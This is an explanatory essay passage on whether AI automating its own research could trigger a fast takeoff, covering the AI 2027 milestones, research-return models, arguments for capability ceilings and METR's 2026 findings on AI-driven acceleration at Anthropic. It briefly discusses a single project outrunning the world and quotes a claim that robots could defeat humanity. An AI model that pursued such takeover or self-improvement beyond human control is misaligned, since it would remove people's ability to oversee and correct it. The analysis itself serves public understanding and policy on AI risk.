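The *AI 2027* scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), bases its takeoff forecast on four milestones rather than on a measured value of $r$. A superhuman coder matches the best engineers at programming, and a superhuman AI researcher matches the best scientists at all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than those scientists, and superintelligence is vastly better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

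For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how many years human researchers would need to cross it on their own, with a fixed amount of computing power. They then estimated a progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster research would go with the AI available at that point. If the multiplier rises smoothly from $m_0$ to $m_1$ while the researchers cross a gap of $Y$ human years, the crossing takes

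$$T=Y\,\frac{1/m_0-1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

| From | To | Human years | Multiplier | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 |

The researchers would do 118 years of work in about ten months, which roughly matches the scenario's dates of March to December 2027. The last step is by far the largest but takes the least time, because the multiplier grows faster than the work required. If experiments or anything else kept the multiplier from rising above 25, the first step would still take about five months, but the other two would take four and a half years. The short takeoff therefore depends mostly on multipliers in the hundreds and thousands, and no laboratory has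 measured any close to that size.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a more detailed model at the end of 2025. It replaces the separate guesses about each gap with one simulation, in which coding work and computing power determine how many experiments a laboratory can run. Progress also depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from their results. Once AI has made coding abundant, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't run many more experiments, so further acceleration has to come from taste.

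That leads to a condition much like the one for $r$. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one 1.4 times as hard. If each doubling also improves the AI's taste enough to get 1.5 times as much out of every experiment, the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long, and progress accelerates. If taste improves the yield only 1.3 times, the next doubling takes 1.08 times as long, and progress slows. The later model shows what researchers would have to measure, but taste is hard to define, and small differences in it can still determine whether progress accelerates or slows.

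### One project against the world

Hanson's main objection is that the loop would be unlikely to let a single project outrun all the others combined. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and repeatedly since, he argued that progress comes from many small innovations spread across the world economy, which companies sell to one another, copy and build on. Suppose one laboratory does 5% of the world's AI research and invents a tool that doubles its speed. Everyone else together still does nearly ten times as much research, and they will probably have a similar tool before long.

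The relevant world may be smaller than that. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of a September 2026 joint paper, says only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. The leading company therefore accounts for much more than a tiny share of that world, and can use its best systems internally before selling them.

A small lead could also grow even if no one keeps a secret for long. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, with $r=2$ and a first doubling of six months, but one is three months behind the other. The leader's software is 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's at the start, and 16 times as efficient when the leader is a month away from the point where the equations give infinite efficiency, though the rival is still only three months behind. With $r=1$, the ratio would stay at 1.4. Hanson's position is strong if returns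 are near or below 1, or if rivals can copy improvements within weeks.

Hanson's objection makes a takeover by a single project less likely, but even if he is right, many companies exchanging improvements could still produce a fast takeoff together. Hanson himself has forecast a virtual economy that doubles every month or even every week.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions, arguing that research gets harder once the easier discoveries have been made. In the 1950s, every billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. He grants that part of the decline comes from the difficulty of keeping track of a large body of knowledge, which AI would do better than people. But he attributes most of it to the problems themselves getting harder, so replacing human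 researchers with AI would not remove it.

He also thinks advocates underestimate how much they are assuming. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In the model he attributes to Bostrom, it grows that much in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A well-known 1960 model with this kind of growth fitted past world population and predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

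The usual reply is that $r$ already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad's own example of the chip industry shows why this matters. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives about 21 doublings, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That puts $r$ at around 5, in line with the 5 to 7 that Forethought reports for computing hardware. Research productivity fell sharply, but $r$ was still far above the level at which a closed loop would accelerate. The chip industry didn't form such a loop because faster chips alone could not do the research or build the factories.

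Thorstad argues that even slightly diminishing returns become severe when they compound over many cycles, but the researchers' speed compounds too. With $r=2$, the twenty-first doubling takes about a thousand times as much research as the first, though by then the researchers work a million times as fast.

His argument is stronger if $r$ falls as the easy ideas run out. Suppose the first doubling takes two months, the second follows the formula with $r=1.5$, and $r$ then drops by 0.1 with each further doubling. The doubling time falls to about four weeks, stays there briefly, then rises. The first seven doublings take just under nine months and make the software 128 times as efficient. The next five take more than 11 months. Thorstad would have been right that growth could not last, but growth would still have been explosive for most of a year. Whether such a spurt reached superintelligence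 would depend on how much room for improvement there was.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways AI research might produce temporary spurts like this. AI may improve only part of the training process, so that the unimproved parts limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). A part may also be close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster.

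### How strong the loop is now

With people still doing much of the research, making AI software twice as efficient does not double research output, so the condition $r>1$ is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to get the strength of the loop:

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{extra research per point of AI capability}\times\text{points gained from better software}$$

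Progress accelerates, even when the numbers of people and chips stop growing, if the product of three quantities is above 1. The first plays the role of $r$ and measures how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research input. Its estimated value is 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research input also roughly tripled. The second is the fraction by which each extra point on the Epoch index raises research output. The third is the number of points gained each time efficiency grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), which is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research output by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

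They have no direct measurement of that increase, so they use a survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated that a version of Claude from spring 2026 made them about four times as productive. At the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had found no conclusive benefit. A fourfold gain over the 16 points of capability between the two models is a factor of $4^{1/16}$ per point, or a gain of about 9%. To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive over the same period.

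Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which makes the first half of that conclusion safer. The input for algorithmic progress makes it less safe. They list several published estimates, and keeping everything else in their calculation the same gives very different results:

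| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (training at small scale) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times (training at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times (all methods) | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| 10 times (all methods) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, Epoch AI's from 2026, the loop would already sustain itself. A more realistic productivity figure could bring the result back below 1. The calculation also uses an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In one Anthropic test, Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than people half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

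A self-sustaining loop might improve only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might keep improving at tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as programming and mathematics, without learning to run a business or judge a vague research proposal. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. However, a system that improves algorithms might also discover a method that lets AI learn anything more efficiently, which would turn narrow progress into the general progress that superintelligence requires.

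The loop also extends beyond the laboratory, since better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. This could make progress accelerate even if software research alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to be slower because it depends on sales, construction and investment. Opposition could slow it further. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

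### The joint warning of September 2026

Two weeks after Cunningham's group published its estimate, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the company employees signed in a personal capacity. Company scientists know better than outsiders how much of their research AI already does, but their employers have an interest in making AI's contribution sound impressive.

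According to GovAI, the paper cites Anthropic's statement that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Automation rose quickly, but the share of work that AI completes doesn't measure how much research has sped up. If that work had taken 26% of a project's time and now took none, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

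According to the paper, full automation would have a much larger effect, because copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to today's thousands. If that is a thousandfold increase and $\lambda$ is 0.5, research would speed up about 32 times, before accounting for bottlenecks. The signatories think preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But InfoCom, citing Axios, reports that they also say hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could stop an explosion or prevent one from starting.

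They urge governments to act before the question is settled, for instance by developing ways to limit how fast capabilities grow. They would also place auditors inside the leading companies and require those companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and how they divide their research spending. With those figures, outsiders could calculate how fast research input is growing, which they now have to guess when they estimate $r$.

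## Looking for a ceiling on capability

If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, this can continue only while there is something left to improve. Computers have physical limits, programs can get only so efficient, and intelligence itself may have a maximum. A fast takeoff could still happen below these limits if they are high enough.

### The best possible agent

Hutter's case for a maximum uses a formal measure of intelligence that he developed with the AI researcher Shane Legg. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that gives an agent observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

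$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu(\pi)$$

The sum covers every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns the maximum of 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others would score 0.5, while an agent that earns 0.8 in all three would score 0.7, so the measure gives more credit for breadth.

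No agent can score more than 1, and the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with infinite computing power. Even AIXI isn't perfect in every environment. If two environments look identical at first, but one rewards pressing the left button and the other the right, no agent can get the first press right in both. Hutter writes that, at face value, a maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

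The maximum score follows largely from the way Legg and Hutter built their measure, because a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, whatever the agents are like. We can't infer from this how close humans come to the maximum. A human might score 90% as much as AIXI, the agent with the highest score, or a millionth as much. Nobody can work out which, because the weights depend on the shortest program that produces each environment, and there is no general method for finding it.

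Hutter's examples of tic-tac-toe and chess show that maximum performance can be easy to reach in one game and impractical in another. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in an afternoon, and after that they can't improve. Perfect chess would require searching every line of play to the end of the game, which no real computer can do. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Programs can keep improving at chess and Go without ever reaching perfect play.

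Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top of the capability scale, given how far we are above dogs and how far dogs are above worms. His main reason for thinking we might be near the top is that behaviour that looked irrational often turns out to make sense once we understand the person's goal. People may therefore be better at achieving their goals than they appear.

### Changing the scale

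Whether intelligence seems to have a ceiling also depends on the scale, as Hutter's rescaling of chess skill from $I$ to $1/(1-I)$ showed. Elo ratings rescale results in a similar way. If a player can expect a share $p$ of the points against a certain opponent, the player's lead in rating is

$$d=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of points | $1/(1-p)$ | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
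| 90% | 10 | 382 |
| 99% | 100 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Every column describes the same games, but a graph of the first would level off, while a graph of the second would shoot upwards. The third rises by about 400 each time the player drops a tenth as many points as before. AI benchmark scores require the same care. A model that answers 99% of a test correctly can barely improve on that test, but it may still be able to improve a great deal on harder questions.

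Hutter prefers the original scale, but he allows that a tiny difference near the top could decide a competition, as fractions of a second do in sport. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from chess. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The Elo formula gives Komodo 94% of the points. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time. Small advantages near a ceiling can therefore matter a great deal when rivals compete. They matter much less in a task such as forecasting rain, where being 1% more accurate is worth about 1% more.

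### Energy, heat and distance

Physics provides firmer limits. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules of heat. An H100, the Nvidia chip from the earlier speed calculations, uses 700 watts to do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules per operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit.

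On ordinary hardware, an operation has to erase more than one bit, so the true gap is smaller. The table uses an assumed 1,000 bits per operation. For the brain, it uses the $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations a second that Hutter cites and a power consumption of about 20 watts.

| | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| H100 | $1.4\times10^{12}$ |
| Human brain | $5\times10^{13}$ to $5\times10^{14}$ |
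| Landauer's limit at 1,000 bits per operation | $3.5\times10^{17}$ |

On these assumptions, the chip could become about 240,000 times as efficient, and the brain is 700 to 7,000 times less efficient than the limit allows. The comparison with the brain is rough, because neurons don't do 16-bit arithmetic. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* similarly estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) within the current paradigm, and by about six in total if it approached Landauer's limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better, but nobody has built a practical one.

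Heat limits how tightly engineers can pack the chips. An H100 has an area of about eight square centimetres, so nearly 90 watts must escape through each square centimetre, more than ten times as much as from a kitchen hotplate. Stacking a thousand such chips into a block would bring them closer together but leave almost no way for the heat to escape.

Spreading chips out makes signals take longer, since light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. This limits serial speed, but the limit is far above what today's hardware can reach. Messages between chips currently take about a microsecond, while light could cross two metres in seven nanoseconds. In Erdil's model of its speed, Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges between chips for each token. If each exchange were a single two-metre trip at the speed of light and nothing else took any time, the model would produce about 470,000 tokens a second,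 roughly 2,000 times Erdil's maximum for today's hardware.

Size limits computers less than it limits brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, three million times slower than light. In the time such a signal takes to cross a 15-centimetre brain, light travels about 450 kilometres. Hutter argues that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would produce a vastly different world, even if growth then stopped.

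### Forecasts that thinking cannot extend

A different argument for a low ceiling is that the world is too unpredictable for great intelligence to be of much use. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), examines it in detail. The clearest case is a chaotic system such as the weather, where small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If the starting error is $e_0$ and errors double every two days, a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance $E$, which takes

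$$T=2\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}\text{ days}$$

Suppose the forecast's error doubles every two days, a rate chosen only for illustration. If the starting error is one hundredth of the tolerance, the forecast stays within tolerance for about 13 days. Measuring ten times as precisely extends that to 20 days, and a million times as precisely to only 53. Each extra day requires about 41% more precision. Better thinking can make fuller use of the measurements, but it can't replace missing ones.

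Sotala accepts that such limits are real but argues that their existence doesn't mean humans are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Most of them had no special expertise in the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. This shows that ordinary forecasters are well below the limit, but not how far below it the best ones are. Sotala also notes that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away.

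The limit for a given forecaster can also move. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had better theories and measurements. Some things that look random to us might be predictable to a system that finds subtler patterns, though others, such as the elections Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, may really depend on chance.

Sotala's more general argument comes from biology. The size of the birth canal, the brain's demand for energy and the slowness of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, but these limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level biology allows. The benefits don't seem to run out within the human range. Sotala cites a long-running study of young Americans in roughly the top 1% of ability. Of the most able quarter, 3% later had tenure at a leading American university,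 compared with 0.4% of the least able quarter. These figures probably overstate the benefit to science as a whole, because people compete for a limited number of such posts.

Speed can also make long forecasts less necessary. Nobody can predict where a broomstick balanced on someone's palm will be in a minute, but the person can keep it upright with constant small corrections. A shorter stick falls faster and needs quicker corrections, so a faster system could balance sticks that a person couldn't. Sotala reaches a similar conclusion about strategy. He thinks an AI system could not make one plan that covered every possibility, but it might adapt to events faster than its human opponents, much as expert players win games without calculating every move in advance. He concludes that we can't rule out rapid growth in AI's real-world capabilities, not that it is likely.

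### Are the important problems too hard?

Computational complexity theory studies how much more work a problem takes as it gets bigger. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different routes, and 20 allow about 61 quadrillion. Nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest route without the work growing exponentially as cities are added. If most important problems are like this, even an enormously powerful AI could solve only slightly larger ones than we can, and it might gain little from doing so.

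The writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to AI research itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his example, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much work, but that only lets it design a mind $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. The new mind is about 70% as intelligent as the system that designed it. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty of this kind would prevent a runaway.

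Branwen replies that the system could at least copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor. More importantly, Naam assumes that each generation has a fixed amount of computation, but a generation could use more computers or keep working for longer. If a mind of intelligence $N$ does $N$ units of work a year, and reaching level $N$ takes $N^2$ units in total, then intelligence rises by half a unit every year indefinitely. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, the same pattern as $r=0.5$ in the model of research returns. Naam's assumption is therefore a reason to expect a slow takeoff, but it doesn't imply a ceiling.

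Branwen also disputes that computationally hard problems stop anyone in practice. Complexity results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people can often make do with approximate answers or easier cases. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by marking a warehouse floor so that robots don't have to find their way by sight. Chess and Go are extremely hard by the standards of complexity theory, yet programs play both far better than people do. In a passage Branwen quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, as long as they had better rules of thumb than ours.

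These replies convincingly rebut the claim that complexity theory keeps AI near human level. They don't show that designing better AI has good shortcuts, and it could turn out to be one of the harder problems. But Branwen's comparison with animals suggests that even poor returns could matter. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Intelligence probably grew much more slowly than neuron counts, but people still came to dominate the planet.

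### How much better the software could get

A takeoff driven only by software would depend on how much programs could improve while running on existing chips. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion with fixed computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms, but he didn't estimate how much better they could get. Forethought puts the possible gain at about 12 orders of magnitude, leaving aside limits that people might impose. With that gain, one chip could do what would take a trillion of the same chips with today's software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the figure at about 13 orders of magnitude.

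Human learning provides one check on such figures. At $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations a second, a brain does roughly $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ operations in its first 30 years. If the first AI system able to take over AI research needed $10^{28}$ operations to train, matching human learning efficiency would reduce that by three or four orders of magnitude. The other eight or nine would have to come from learning far more efficiently than people do. Brains evolved under little pressure to learn as efficiently as possible, so further gains are plausible, but no brain or program has demonstrated them.

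Davidson and Houlden assume in their simulation that a software explosion eventually "fizzles out" as it approaches such a limit. In the comments on *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, one of them agreed that the distance to the limit is much more uncertain than their range implies. He added that a week of research and interviews might substantially improve the estimate, which suggests how preliminary it is.

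Past progress gives little sign that the limit is close. Twelve orders of magnitude would last 12 years at a gain of ten times a year, the highest of the estimates given earlier, and 25 years at three times a year. But Epoch AI warns in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* that changing some of the statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates nearly tenfold. It also thinks most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, the gain could run out sooner, because developers can remove the errors and repetition from their data only once.

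Suppose that AI takes over the research and software efficiency then doubles every month, the fast end of the range that Forethought considered for the start of full automation. The next table shows how long it would take to reach limits at different distances:

| Room for improvement | Doublings available | Months to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 20 | 20 |
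| 1 trillion times | 40 | 40 |

With monthly doublings, the software would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year, so only the first two limits would stop progress within that time. Progress would probably slow before reaching a limit, so a somewhat more distant one could also matter. But even if Forethought's estimate were a million times too high, there would still be room for more than a year of such doublings.

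A ceiling on capability would prevent a fast takeoff only if it held AI near human level across most kinds of intellectual work, and none of these arguments shows that such a low ceiling exists. Branwen compares the situation to a runaway train, which can escape its driver's control without approaching the speed of light.

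## Reading the observations that tell the scenarios apart

Returns to AI research may be above or below the level at which progress accelerates, and nobody has found a limit low enough to rule out a fast takeoff. Better evidence has to come from how AI research changes as AI does more of it. Some of the figures are now public. The most detailed come from METR, the evaluation group behind the "time horizon", which published a report on November 5, 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks.

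| Observation | A fast takeoff predicts | The bounded accounts predict | Latest reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI research | The speedup grows with each new model | Limited effect: it levels off early. Limited scope: it stays within easily checked work. Low ceiling: it grows, then achieves less and less | Anthropic's models improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI | The tests favour easily checked tasks, and most of the evidence is secret |
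| Human help in long research tasks | It falls towards zero | Limited scope: it stays high for unfamiliar work. Otherwise it may fall | People stepped in on over half of OpenAI's successful 4–8-hour tasks | People may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The line bends upwards | Limited effect: it stays fairly straight. Low ceiling: it flattens | 14 to 16 points a year since 2024 | Compute and staff grew too, and the best models may be unreleased |
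| METR's time horizon | It doubles faster and faster | Limited scope: it grows only on tasks like those in the test. Low ceiling: it flattens | At least 16 hours | The test has too few long tasks |
| World output | It may double within a year without warning | It does not double within a few years | Growth of about 3% a year | It may not react until very late |
| Progress in fields that need physical tests | It follows soon after progress in software | Limited scope: it may never follow. Limited effect: it follows slowly | Mathematics is far ahead of laboratory work | The figures come from different models and different kinds of test |

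### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). METR saw test scores for unreleased models and figures for training compute, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

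Overall, METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that the pace has roughly doubled. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The cause of the acceleration matters more to the argument from speed than its size. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

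Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" caused by AI, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts at a doubling of the pace. In July, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained doubling, though Mowshowitz reports that it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The published estimate is 1.7, but its uncertainty range includes 2.

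The result depends on models the public can't use. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could have seen one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress.

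METR lists reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in AI's general usefulness. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

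Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and would have shown competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

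Even if AI really has doubled the pace of research, that doesn't show that each improvement speeds up the next. AI could act like a better tool, raising the pace from 1 to 2 and no further. Or each improvement could raise the pace again, from 2 to 3 and then to 4.5. In both cases, the first measurement after the change is 2. METR found that researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

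### From busier researchers to faster progress

Other measures of AI's contribution give much larger numbers. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what employees had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the question.

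METR has a good reason to distrust such answers, because a trial it ran in 2025 showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes the trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they needed to do and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown itself is weak evidence about the effect of AI in late 2026.

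Code output can be measured without asking people for their opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates from this that coding agents must have made researchers at least twice as productive, even though coding is only part of their job. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before AI, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

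When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor than their work does, since it also depends on experiments and on the growth of training compute. In April, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, estimated that researchers working four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) suggested that engineers working 1.6 times as fast would make progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Amdahl's law can reconcile the employees' answers with METR's result in the same way. If people do part of their work 12 times as fast and the whole project goes 1.7 times as fast, that part originally took about 45% of the time.

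Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. That figure measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much it sped the work up, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at the company by mid-2027 and comes plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The share has risen so quickly that the extrapolation isn't far-fetched. But AI probably took over the easiest quarter of the work first, and automating the rest could go much more slowly.

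### Long tasks

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For years it was the most popular evidence that AI was approaching the ability to do research alone. METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated a recent growth rate of about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, used a sizeable share of training compute and could no longer expand so quickly.

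METR later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that this is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. Adding tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

The estimates were already sensitive to small changes in the results before that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, from a test with 14 samples. The success rate therefore fell very gradually as tasks got longer, so a small change in that rate changes the estimated horizon a lot. If the model had solved one more task out of 14 near the 50% point, its horizon would have been about 1.6 times as long, which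 is roughly the growth METR originally expected in five months.

AI agents look less capable in data from real work. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OpenAI's data on its own agents, which showed that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. This is compatible with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tests, because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring.

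Ramez Naam emphasizes this difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. He thinks tests select for clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them, and that forecasts based on tests share this bias.

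Naam is right that such data deserve more weight than tests as evidence of how much AI can do unaided, but they are weaker evidence of growth in that ability. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and if they choose harder ones as it improves, its success rate can stay the same. The figures also cover only about four months at one company. Naam notes that he used little Anthropic data because Anthropic hadn't published anything as detailed.

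Naam estimated in an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, compared with 0.56 in the central estimate by Cunningham's group. If Naam is right, even a large error in METR's measurement would leave the loop well short of an explosion, whereas the estimate by Cunningham's group implies that the loop would sustain itself at less than twice its current strength.

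### Why the capability line stays straight

The best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, depending on the dates compared. Epoch AI found that it rose more slowly before then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted straight lines and upward-bending curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the fourth showed none. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer. A new method like this can increase the rate of progress once, but if AI improving AI were responsible, the rate would have to keep increasing.

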